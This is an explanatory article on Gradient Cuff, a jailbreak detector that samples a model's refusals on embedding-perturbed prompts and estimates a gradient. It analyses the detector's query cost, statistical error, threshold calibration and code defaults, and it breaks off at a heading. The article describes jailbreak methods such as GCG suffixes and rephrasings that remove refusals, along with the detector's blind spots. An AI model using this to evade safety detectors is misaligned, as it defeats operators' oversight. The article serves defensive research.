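# Query Cost and Variance Limits of Black-Box Gradient Probing for Detecting Unsafe Prompts

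## What is gradient probing of a model's refusals?

Gradient probing is a way of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. The detector makes slightly altered copies of a prompt, has the model answer each copy several times, and estimates how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes between the original and the copies. If the change is sharp enough, the detector blocks the prompt. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) describes the best-known detector of this kind, also called Gradient Cuff. Researchers still compare newer defenses with it, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

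### Refusal as a probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ from the first word, so that one begins with an apology and the other with "Sure". A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

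*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's verdict on the same request (refusal, partial help or full compliance) changes with the random seed and temperature. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request twenty times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. The verdict varied across the twenty answers for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose verdict varied across the five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

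A model's responses can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped. This happens because a server processes many prompts together, and the make-up of each batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), GPT-5.1 Chat refused one prompt in 6 of 20 runs and then in 3 of 20 in another round of testing, under supposedly deterministic settings.

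It therefore makes sense to give each prompt x a refusal probability, p(x), the chance that a sampled answer to x is a refusal. Hu and colleagues work with its complement, which they call the refusal loss:

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

So φ(x) is the chance of a non-refusal. (The word "loss" is a little misleading here, because for an ordinary request a high refusal loss is what everybody wants.) Nobody can read φ(x) off the model directly. The detector has to sample N answers, count the refusals and use the estimate

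f(x) = 1 − (refusals among the N answers) / N

If three answers out of ten are refusals, f(x) is 0.7. Each answer takes one query, and the work this kind of detector does is measured in queries.

That formula assumes that refusals are identified correctly and that the N answers are independent, each with the same probability of being a refusal. Gradient Cuff identifies refusals by checking for a short list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so it would count an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also assumes independence and a constant probability, but calls this a practical approximation because answers from one server can share hidden conditions, which make the estimate look more certain than it is.

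The value of the refusal loss φ is enough to detect some malicious prompts, because the operator can block any prompt the model refuses more often than not. But φ is near 1 both for a successful jailbreak and for a harmless request, such as one for a love poem. To tell them apart, the detector has to measure how φ changes near each prompt.

### What "nearby" means for a prompt

The smallest possible edit to a prompt's text is a single character, which may do nothing or may change the meaning entirely. The model, however, converts the text into numbers, which can be changed in much smaller steps. According to the documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* for vLLM, which is software for running language models, a tokenizer first turns the text into token numbers. The model then uses a learned table to replace each token with a vector called an embedding. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2,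 one of the two models on which Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. This length is called the embedding dimension, d.

A detector can change an embedding by any amount, however small. The model also processes vectors that match no token in its vocabulary, so the detector can test inputs that no user could type. Gradient Cuff adds the same small random vector to every token's embedding, so the gradient it estimates has d components regardless of the prompt's length.

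### Slopes from function values

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes along each of its variables. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. A directional derivative is the slope along any chosen direction. A finite difference approximates that slope by evaluating the function before and after a step in that direction and dividing the change by the length of the step.

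Take F(a, b) = a² + 3b at the point (2, 1), where F is 7. The gradient there is (4, 3), which has length 5. Suppose someone can evaluate F but has never seen its formula, and probes it along the direction (0.8, −0.6). The true slope in that direction is 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4. A step of length 0.1 leads to the point (2.08, 0.94), where F is 7.1464, so the finite difference is 0.1464 / 0.1, or about 1.46, which is close to the true slope. A step of length 1 gives 2.04, because the slope changes along the step and the finite difference averages it.

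The probe measured a slope of about 1.4 on a surface whose steepest slope is 5. Along (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to the gradient, the true slope is zero, so a probe would measure a slope near zero. Probing one direction therefore reveals little about the whole gradient. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) compares two standard ways to estimate the full gradient. One is to step along each coordinate in turn. Counting the starting point, this takes three evaluations for F and 4,097 for a function of 4,096 variables. Each evaluation of a refusal rate requires a batch of sampled answers. The other way is to probe a handful of random directions and combine the results.

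Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences*, write the random-direction estimate as

g = (d / P) × the sum, over P directions u, of (finite difference along u) × u

Here the directions have length 1, and the factor d compensates for each probe measuring only one direction out of d. The single probe above, with d = 2 and P = 1, gives 2 × 1.464 × (0.8, −0.6), or roughly (2.34, −1.76). The true gradient is (4, 3), so the estimate is too short and its second component has the wrong sign. The average of such estimates over many random directions is close to the gradient.

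This is a zeroth-order estimate, meaning it uses only function values. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that use such estimates. Those methods normally follow the estimated gradient step by step to minimize a function. A jailbreak detector estimates the gradient at only one point and uses its length as the prompt's score.

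Hu and colleagues conclude that the exact gradient of φ is infeasible to obtain, so they use function values instead. The operator of a model could run backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, which computes exact slopes by working backwards through the network. But between the embedding and the verdict, φ also includes a random draw of words and a search for set phrases, and both of these jump from one outcome to another with no slope in between.

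### The fragility hypothesis

Gradient probing is worth doing only if jailbreaks and ordinary requests differ in slope. The hypothesis is that a small disturbance to a jailbreak brings the refusal back, while a small disturbance to an ordinary request doesn't cause one.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that a small change to a working jailbreak should make it fail. Jailbreak methods typically start from a plainly malicious request, which the model refuses, and revise it repeatedly until the model complies. The many rounds this takes suggest that working jailbreaks are rare and scattered among failed ones.

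Hu and colleagues plotted the refusal loss around 100 ordinary prompts and 100 jailbreaks by moving the prompts' embeddings along two random directions. The jailbreaks came from GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that, for the model Vicuna-7B, the loss is flat and close to 1 around the ordinary prompts, but around the jailbreaks it peaks at the unaltered prompt and drops quickly on all sides.

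The plot shows an average over 100 prompts and covers one type of attack. The average could change smoothly even if the value for each prompt drops abruptly, as long as the drops occur at different distances.

Lin and colleagues scanned individual prompts across five attack methods and several models. They added noise to the embeddings and tested the whole range of strengths in small increments. Every jailbreak they sampled was refused at some strength, but the scans found no refusals for benign prompts. Strengths that triggered a refusal alternated with strengths that did nothing, whereas the researchers had expected a ring of refusals around a center with none. Very strong noise turned the answers into gibberish.

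This supports a weaker kind of fragility than gradient probing requires. A search that can try hundreds of strengths succeeds if there is a refusal anywhere in the range, whereas a slope estimate from a few probes succeeds only if the refusal rate changes at the distance it probes.

A small change to a prompt can also remove a refusal. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) slightly altered the text of prompts that induce refusals. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still refused more than 94% of the altered versions, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one variant that was not refused. The length of a gradient has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a change that restores a refusal from one that removes it. This hardly matters for a malicious prompt, which the operator wants blocked either way. But a harmless request on a sensitive subject could lie near the same boundary, have an equally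 large gradient, and be blocked by mistake. Hu and colleagues drew their benign prompts from everyday chatbot conversations and removed the ones flagged as toxic, so their plot provides little evidence about such requests.

### Who can run such a detector

"Black-box" has more than one meaning in this field. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies it to attackers who can query a system but have little or no knowledge of its internals. In gradient probing, it describes the refusal function, which the detector evaluates but never differentiates. A detector can be black-box in this sense and still require access that outsiders lack, so it is useful to distinguish three levels of access.

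A detector with text-only access can only send prompts and read the model's answers. It can alter a prompt by swapping characters or rephrasing, as several rival defenses do, but it can't add a small vector to the prompt's embeddings.

Gradient Cuff needs no backpropagation, but it must write its own vectors into the embedding layer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class knowledge of input embeddings as grey-box access, between seeing only outputs and seeing everything. Public interfaces to commercial models generally take text, and even vLLM accepts embeddings only if the operator enables the option. Its documentation warns that malformed input may crash the engine and advises enabling the option only for trusted users. Hu and colleagues say that the developer of a closed model would have to deploy their method.

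Casper and colleagues use the term "white-box" for full access to a model's weights and gradients. Full gradient access allows backpropagation, which Token Highlighter, a later defense that Chen describes, uses to find the tokens in a prompt that push the model hardest towards an agreeable opening phrase. This works because the probability of a fixed phrase changes smoothly with the embeddings, unlike the result of a keyword check on sampled text.

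Someone without access to a model's embeddings can partly work around the embedding requirement. Lin and colleagues searched for effective noise on an open model, converted the disturbed embeddings into the nearest real words, and sent the text to two closed models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. A single converted prompt transferred poorly, but sending many candidates and checking whether any were refused worked substantially better.

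### Detection as a hypothesis test

Every detector, whatever its access to the model, must decide whether to flag a prompt. Chen treats this decision as a binary hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for choosing between two explanations of data. The null hypothesis is that the prompt is legitimate, and the alternative is that it attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The detector computes a number called the test statistic from the data and rejects the null hypothesis if it passes a threshold. In gradient probing, the test statistic is the gradient-norm score, which is the length of the estimated gradient.

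The form is classical except that, as Chen points out, no formula defines a harmful request or answer, so a judge function has to classify them. The judge may be a keyword list or another language model, and either can be wrong.

Two rates describe how well the test does. The true positive rate is the share of malicious prompts that the detector blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers commonly choose the threshold that blocks a fixed share of a set of benign prompts, say 5%, and report the true positive rate at that threshold. Another summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve that the two rates trace as the threshold moves. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

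The true and false positive rates don't depend on how common jailbreaks are, but the share of blocked prompts that are jailbreaks does. If a hypothetical service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% blocks 80 jailbreaks and 495 ordinary requests. Even a false positive rate that sounds small can therefore mean that most blocked prompts are ordinary requests.

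Published rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as refused if either stage of Gradient Cuff stops it or if the protected model then declines to answer. Their true positive rates therefore reflect both the detector and the model's own safety training.

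## How does Gradient Cuff score a prompt?

Gradient Cuff checks a prompt in two stages. First, the protected model answers the prompt several times, and the detector blocks the prompt if most of the answers are refusals. If the prompt passes, the detector perturbs its embeddings to estimate the gradient of the refusal loss, and blocks the prompt if the estimated gradient's norm is too large. When either stage blocks a prompt, the user gets the fixed reply "I cannot fulfill your request." Otherwise, the model writes a new answer for the user.

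In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues sampled N = 10 answers per point and used P = 10 random directions with a smoothing parameter of μ = 0.02. They set the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The refusal probability depends on these two sampling settings as well as on the prompt. At temperature 0, the ten verdicts would nearly always agree, so f would almost always be 0 or 1, and ten queries would give little more information than one.

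### Stage one: counting refusals

The model answers the unaltered prompt ten times, and the detector searches each answer for ten phrases. Three are ways of saying sorry, four are ways of saying the model is unable or not able to do something, and the rest are "I apologize", "I cannot" and "I can't". A match anywhere in the answer counts as a refusal, so a poem with the line "I cannot sleep" would count as one.

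The detector then computes f(x), which is 1 minus the share of refusals, and blocks the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5. With ten answers, it blocks a prompt that gets six or more refusals. A prompt with five refusals has an f(x) of exactly 0.5 and passes.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the answers are independent and each is a refusal with probability p, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution. The chance of getting at least six is then a matter of calculation:

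| Refusal probability p | Chance that stage one blocks the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% |
| 0.6 | 63.3% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% |
| 0.8 | 96.7% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% |

A prompt that the model refuses with probability p = 0.4 should pass, because the model answers it more often than not, but stage one blocks it about 17% of the time. A prompt with p = 0.6 should be blocked, but it passes about 37% of the time. The second error is more common because ties count as passes. Sampling 40 answers instead of ten would cut the 17% to about 7%, but it would take four times as many queries.

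Both errors are less harmful than they may seem. Blocking a prompt with p = 0.4 does harm only if the prompt is benign, and a model with sensible safety training should seldom refuse a benign prompt that often. A malicious prompt with p = 0.6 that passes stage one must still pass stage two, and if it does, the model still refuses it 60% of the time when it generates the final answer.

Jailbreaks that the model rarely refuses are the bigger problem. TrustSafeAI, which hosts a demonstration page for the method, calls the 0.5 cut-off a naive detector, and Hu and colleagues write that the cut-off alone has only limited effect against jailbreaks.

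### The landscape plots

The idea for stage two came from the plots in which the refusal loss was flat around ordinary prompts and steep around jailbreaks. To make them, Hu and colleagues drew two random vectors, u and v, and computed

F(α, β) = the average, over 100 prompts x, of f(e(x) ⊕ (αu + βv))

Here e(x) is the prompt's list of token embeddings, and ⊕ adds the same vector to each one. The numbers α and β each ran from −0.02 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001, giving a 41 × 41 grid of 1,681 points. The researchers plotted one surface for the ordinary prompts and one for the GCG jailbreaks, on both LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B.

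Because each surface is an average, the flat ones are more informative about single prompts than the steep ones. Since f cannot exceed 1, an average of 0.98 at a grid point means that at most 4 of the 100 prompts have an f of 0.5 or less there. An average near 1 across the whole grid therefore means that nearly all the ordinary prompts stay near 1 at any given point. But an average of 0.5 among the jailbreaks could mean that the model refuses every one of them half the time, or that it always refuses 50 of them and never refuses the other 50. In the second case, half the jailbreaks would show no change at that point, and a detector that probed there would miss them.

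Stage two multiplies its random vectors by 0.02, so each probe moves about the distance from the center of the grid plot to the middle of an edge.

### Stage two: estimating the gradient

For a prompt that passes stage one, the detector does the following:

1. It draws a random vector u with d components, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, d is 4,096.
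2. It multiplies u by μ and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt.
3. The model answers the perturbed prompt N times, and the detector computes f at the perturbed point by the same keyword search.
4. The detector subtracts f(x) from this value to get D, the change in refusal rate along u. (D is negative when refusals become more common, because f is the share of non-refusals.)
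5. It repeats these steps until it has P directions, and combines them into

g(x) = (1 / P) × the sum, over P directions u, of (D / μ) × u

The detector blocks the prompt if the length of g(x), its gradient-norm score, exceeds a threshold t.

The version of this formula for directions of length 1 includes a factor of d. The Gaussian version doesn't need it because a Gaussian vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d. That length enters the formula twice, in the size of the probe step and in the vector u at the end, which together contribute a factor of about d.

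All P differences use the same f(x), which the detector already has from stage one. Stage two therefore adds N × P = 100 queries to the first ten, for a total of N(P + 1) = 110. A prompt that fails stage one takes only ten queries. Generating the answer the user sees takes one more query.

Hu and colleagues justify adding the same vector to every token embedding by defining the prompt's embedding as the mean of its token embeddings, which shifts by that vector too. But the mean doesn't determine the refusal probability. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same mean embedding, and a model may treat them differently. Stage two estimates the slope of φ as all the tokens move together. By the chain rule, this slope is the sum of the gradients for the separate tokens, so token gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. A prompt could therefore be very sensitive to changes in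 single words and still get a low score.

### From refusal counts to a score

A short calculation turns the score into something easier to picture. Random Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions are all about 64 long (the square root of 4,096), and the angle between any two is typically within about a degree of a right angle. Pythagoras's theorem then gives, to a good approximation,

score ≈ (√d / (Pμ)) × √(the sum of D² over the P directions)

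With the published settings, the first factor is 64 / (10 × 0.02), or 320. No D can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the score can be at most about 320 × √10, or 1,012. An ordinary prompt that draws no refusals in the 110 answers scores exactly zero.

### Setting the threshold

The operator calibrates the threshold for gradient length on a collection of benign prompts, because the formula doesn't determine it. Hu and colleagues let the detector block up to 5% of these prompts.

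Suppose the collection has 1,000 prompts, so the detector may block 50. If stage one blocks 12, stage two may block another 38. The operator sorts the scores of the remaining 988 prompts from highest to lowest and makes the 39th score the threshold. Stage two blocks only prompts that score above it, so it blocks the top 38 (or fewer, if some scores are tied). If stage one blocks more than 50 prompts, no threshold can meet the target.

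This procedure requires benign prompts that resemble what users will send, but no jailbreaks, so the operator doesn't have to guess which attacks will come. Hu and colleagues took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and removed those that were very short, toxic, or not instructions. They set aside 100 of the rest for testing and calibrated on the others.

The resulting thresholds were 429.33 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 131.19 for Vicuna-7B. By the approximation above, a prompt reaches the LLaMA-2 threshold if its refusal rate changes by about 0.42 in every direction, and the Vicuna threshold if it changes by about 0.13. The LLaMA-2 threshold could be higher because the highest-scoring benign prompts are less stable on that model, or because stage one had already used more of the 5% there. An operator can't reuse a threshold on another model or after changing N, P,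 μ or the temperature, since each of these affects the scores.

### One prompt from start to finish

The refusal counts in this example are invented. A jailbreak arrives, and the model refuses it in two of ten answers. Its f is 0.8, so it passes stage one. The detector then perturbs it in ten random directions and gets these results:

| Direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
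| Refusals in ten answers | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| f at the perturbed point | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The squares of the D values add up to 2.20. The square root of that is 1.483, and multiplying by 320 gives a score of about 475. This is above both thresholds, though only slightly above the one for LLaMA-2, so the detector blocks the prompt on either model.

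Now take a harmless prompt that the model never refuses in stage one. In stage two, one perturbed copy draws four refusals, two others draw one each, and the remaining seven draw none. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18, and the score is about 136. LLaMA-2's threshold would let this prompt through, but Vicuna's would block it because of six refusals in 110 answers. The formula squares each D, so refusals concentrated in one copy raise the score more. If the six refusals were spread over six copies, the sum would be only 0.06 and the score about 78, which passes on both models.

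### The missing 1/P and the released code

Hu and colleagues omit the factor 1/P from the formula for g(x) in both the preprint and the conference version. The printed formula therefore adds up P estimates of the gradient instead of averaging them, so the result grows with P rather than approaching the true gradient as the paper's Theorem 1 requires.

This looks like an error in the printed formula, because the reported scores fit the version with 1/P. For GCG jailbreaks on LLaMA-2, the median score and the 75th percentile are both 1,013.24. This repeated value is probably the maximum possible score, which works out to about 1,012 with the factor and about 10,119 without it. If so, the refusal rate for at least half of these jailbreaks changed from one extreme to the other in all ten directions.

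The exact repetition also suggests that the detector used the same ten random vectors for every prompt. If it had drawn new ones each time, small differences in their lengths and angles would have changed the ceiling by about 11 points from one prompt to the next.

Leaving out 1/P makes every score ten times as large without changing the ranking, so it does no harm if the operator computes the threshold with the same formula. But if the operator combines the printed formula with the published thresholds, a single stray refusal in one perturbed copy would give a prompt a score of about 320, well over Vicuna's threshold of 131.19, and the detector would block many ordinary prompts.

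The README in Hu and colleagues' code release lists the settings but not the estimator's formula. Its defaults for N, P, μ, temperature and top-p match the paper, and it fixes the random seed at 13, which is consistent with the repeated scores. It also caps the text at 128 tokens, so the keyword search would miss a refusal that comes late in a long answer. It calls μ the "perturbation radius", although a probe travels about 64 times μ, or 1.28.

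The default threshold in the README is 100, less than a quarter of the calibrated value, and the sample command for LLaMA-2-7B doesn't change it. If the code divides by P, one extra refusal in each of the ten perturbed copies would give a prompt a score of about 101, enough to block it. The sample command therefore runs a stricter detector than the one in the paper, and it will block more than 5% of the benign prompts that Hu and colleagues used for calibration. The script also accepts only whole numbers for μ on the command line, so a user who wants to try 0.01 or 0.05 has to edit the code.

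## How many queries does a gradient estimate need?

Gradient Cuff estimates a gradient with 4,096 components from ten random directions. Standard results on zeroth-order estimates give the likely error of such an estimate and the number of directions needed for a good one. That number is in the thousands, and each direction requires ten queries.

### Three sets of directions

Coordinate steps, Gaussian vectors and vectors of length 1 (whose tips all lie on a sphere) lead to three estimators. With D = f(x + μu) − f(x) as before, they compare as follows:

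| Directions | Estimate of the gradient | Evaluations, forward | Evaluations, central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate axes | sum of (D / μ) × u over all d axes | d + 1 | 2d |
| Gaussian | (1 / P) × sum of (D / μ) × u | P + 1 | 2P |
| Sphere | (d / P) × sum of (D / μ) × u | P + 1 | 2P |

These are forward estimates, which step one way from the starting point. A central estimate steps both ways and replaces D with half of f(x + μu) − f(x − μu). This takes up to twice as many queries but cancels much of the error from curvature. In the earlier example, F(a, b) = a² + 3b at (2, 1), F is 7 and the slope along a is 4. A forward step of length 1 along a gives F = 12, so the forward estimate is 12 − 7 = 5. A step the other way gives F = 4, so the central estimate is (12 − 4) / 2 = 4, which is exact.

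With ten answers per evaluation, forward coordinate differences would take 40,970 queries for a single prompt and central differences would take 81,920, compared with 110 for Gradient Cuff. A version of Gradient Cuff that used central differences in ten directions would take 210, because stage one would still need ten answers to the unaltered prompt.

### The error with ten directions

Suppose the function is linear and every evaluation is exact. Coordinate differences then recover the gradient without error, but estimates from random directions still have an error, whose size follows from a short derivation.

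Let G be the length of the true gradient. Gaussian vectors have no preferred direction, so the axes can be turned until the gradient points along the first one. A probe along u = (u₁, u₂, …, u_d) then measures a slope of exactly G × u₁, and the estimate from this one direction is G × u₁ × u. Its components behave like this:

- The first component is G × u₁². Its average is G, which is correct, and its variance is 2G².
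- Each of the other d − 1 components is G × u₁ × uⱼ. Its average is 0, also correct, and its variance is G².

The variances add up to (d + 1)G². Averaging over P independent directions divides this by P, so the relative squared error (the average squared length of the error, divided by the squared length of the gradient) is

(d + 1) / P

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021) derive the same expression in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. With d = 4,096 and P = 10, it equals 409.7. The square root is 20.2, so the error is about 20 times as long as the gradient.

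Almost all of this error is in the 4,095 components that should be zero. Each is typically off by only 0.32 G, but together they make the estimate about 20 times too long and leave it pointing about 87 degrees away from the true gradient, which is only slightly better than a random direction.

The sphere version does no better, with a relative squared error of (d − 1) / P. Making the ten directions perpendicular reduces it to (d − P) / P, or 408.6. The central form doesn't help either, because it gives the same answer as the forward form on a linear function.

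Berahas and colleagues tested the Gaussian case by simulation on a linear function of 32 variables, with 10,000 runs for each number of directions. With one direction, the error was at least as long as the gradient in every run. With 128 directions, or four per dimension, the error was less than half the gradient's length in only about half the runs. This agrees well with the formula, which predicts a typical relative error of 0.51 for 128 directions.

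### Why better arithmetic can't rescue ten probes

Part of the error comes from averaging, which wastes information. With d Gaussian directions in d dimensions, the averaged estimate still has an error about as large as the gradient itself. The same measurements are enough to find the gradient exactly, because each one gives a linear equation in the gradient's d unknown components, and d independent equations have a single solution. Berahas and colleagues call solving these equations linear interpolation, and they compare the two methods to explain why averaging over random directions gives less accurate gradients.

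Ten equations in 4,096 unknowns determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the ten-dimensional space spanned by the probes, leaving 4,086 dimensions unobserved. If the gradient bears no special relation to the probes, the observed part holds on average 10/4,096, or about 0.24%, of its squared length. The best guess for the rest is zero, which gives the gradient estimate a relative error of 0.999.

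This sets a minimum number of probes for any method with no prior information about the gradient's direction. For a relative error of 0.5, the unobserved part of the gradient can account for at most a quarter of its squared length, so the probes must cover three quarters of the dimensions, or 3,072 directions, even if every evaluation is exact.

### Sufficient and necessary numbers of directions

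Real functions curve, and real evaluations are noisy. Berahas and colleagues allow for both. They assume that no evaluation is off by more than a known amount, ε_f, and that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their bounds on the length of the error for forward estimates are:

| Directions | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Coordinate axes | √d Lμ / 2 + 2√d ε_f / μ |
| Gaussian | √d Lμ + √d ε_f / μ + r |
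| Sphere | Lμ + d ε_f / μ + r |

In each row, the first term comes from curvature and the second from noise. A larger smoothing radius μ raises the curvature term and lowers the noise term, so choosing μ is a compromise. The Gaussian and sphere rows look different only because a Gaussian probe travels about μ√d and a sphere probe travels μ. Their first two terms agree when written for the same distance.

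The extra term r is the error from using a limited number of random directions. It doesn't shrink to zero as μ does. For the Gaussian estimate, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

P ≥ (3d / δr²) × (3G² + L²μ²(d + 2)(d + 4) / 4 + 4ε_f² / μ²)

Halving r therefore takes four times as many directions.

Berahas and colleagues use these bounds to calculate how many directions are enough to keep the total error below a fraction θ of the gradient's length. A natural target is θ = 0.5, because the optimization theory they build on requires a relative error below one half. The next table applies their formulas to d = 4,096, θ = 0.5 and a failure probability of δ = 0.1, and includes two direct calculations for the noiseless linear case.

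| Estimator | Directions | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, noiseless linear function | 3,072 | Necessary (calculation above) |
| Coordinate differences | 4,096 | Sufficient, and necessary for a guarantee |
| Gaussian, noiseless linear function | 6,023 | Necessary |
| Gaussian, noiseless linear function | 17,600 | Sufficient (calculation) |
| Gaussian, general case | 5.9 million, or 1.5 million by a sharper formula | Sufficient |
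| Sphere, general case | 4.4 million, or 1.2 million by a sharper formula | Sufficient |

Coordinate differences need all 4,096 axes for a guarantee because the gradient might lie entirely along one that the estimator skipped.

The figures in the millions are sufficient, but they have not been shown to be necessary. The sharper Gaussian formula has a leading term of about 9d / (δθ²), or 90d / θ² at δ = 0.1. Berahas and colleagues think the dependence on δ is too pessimistic and attribute this to Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is often loose. They also call their necessary number weak, because it is lower than the number of directions their simulations required.

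The figure of 17,600 directions comes from combining their formula for the fourth power of the error with a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared error varies by only about 2.5% from one set of directions to the next, so the typical case is close to the worst likely one. For a noiseless linear function, the number of directions needed is between 6,023 and 17,600, and the formula (d + 1) / P implies that it is near the top of that range. At ten answers per point, 17,600 directions would take about 176,000 queries, more than four times as many as coordinate differences would take.

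Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no advantage over finite differences in standard optimization methods such as line search. They leave open the possibility that randomness helps in some noisy settings.

The sufficient numbers apply only when the gradient is also long enough to stand out from the noise, a condition that a refusal loss cannot meet in practice. At the settings above, the gradient's length must be at least 256 × √(Lε_f) for coordinate differences and 49,152 × √(Lε_f) for Gaussian directions. But a refusal loss always lies between 0 and 1, which limits its gradient to a length of √L. If it were any steeper, the function would overshoot 0 or 1 before it could level off. The coordinate guarantee therefore requires every evaluation to be accurate to within 1/65,536, and the Gaussian guarantee to within about one part in 2.4 billion. With ten answers per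 point, f moves in steps of 0.1, which is far too coarse for either guarantee.

That calculation means the guarantees from Berahas and colleagues don't cover a gradient estimated from a handful of sampled refusals. The estimates may still be good, because the guarantees allow for the worst possible noise at every point, whereas independent sampling errors partly cancel in an average.

### Lower bounds from optimization

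Most of the theory is about minimizing a function over many steps, which is harder than estimating one gradient. The results show how the number of queries needed varies with the dimension and how strongly it depends on the kind of noise.

Nesterov and Spokoiny pioneered a method that uses one random direction and two evaluations per step. According to Berahas and colleagues, its steps must be d times shorter than with an accurate gradient, so it needs d times as many, which offsets the saving on each estimate.

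Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex functions of d variables (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) whose values depend on a random draw. A method that uses full gradients takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the minimum. With only two function evaluations per step, the number rises to the order of d/ε², and they proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Using m directions per step cuts the number of steps by a factor of m until m reaches d, when the number is about the same as with full gradients. For functions with kinks, their method falls short of the optimum by a logarithmic factor. Shamir (2015), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, gave a simple algorithm that is optimal for those too.

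With only one evaluation per random draw, the number of queries needed rises to at least the order of d²/ε². Duchi and colleagues obtained this bound by extending an earlier argument of Shamir's. For d = 4,096, a second evaluation reduces the number of queries by a factor of thousands. It helps this much because both evaluations share the same random draw, so a draw that raises both values by the same amount doesn't change their difference.

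Gradient Cuff also subtracts one value from another, but it doesn't get this benefit because the model's answers to the perturbed copy are sampled independently of its answers to the original. The sampling errors in the two refusal rates therefore add up instead of cancelling, and the favorable two-evaluation rates don't apply.

A closer match is the noise in Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, who gave every evaluation its own independent error with variance σ². They proved that after T evaluations, even the best method is off by at least a constant times

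√(dσ² / T)

on the hardest function in their class. To prove this, they built a large family of bowls with minima at different corners of a tiny cube. The bowls are so alike that T noisy evaluations can't reliably tell which one the method is looking at. The bound holds even for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere and are the easiest to minimize. On those, methods with noisy gradients reduce their error in proportion to 1/T. A hundred times as many evaluations therefore makes the error a hundred times smaller with gradients, but at best ten times smaller without them.

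For a refusal rate based on N answers, σ² is p(1 − p) / N. With this substitution, the bound depends on N and T only through their product, N × T, which is the total number of queries. The bound is therefore the same whether a method uses those queries for many rough evaluations or a few careful ones. Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with the two-evaluation results because the noise models are incompatible.

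The number of queries needed still depends on dimension when there is no noise. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a near-quadratic lower bound for deterministic methods that receive exact function values and have unlimited computing power. The bound holds because, after too few evaluations, two functions can match every value seen so far and yet have no good solution in common. The theorem doesn't cover methods that draw random directions.

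None of these results directly limits a jailbreak detector, and a refusal loss is unlikely to be convex. But they do explain why a poor gradient estimate can be good enough in optimization. An optimizer takes thousands of steps, each with fresh random directions, so the errors largely average out, but a detector does not benefit from this averaging.

### Can a low effective rank cut the cost?

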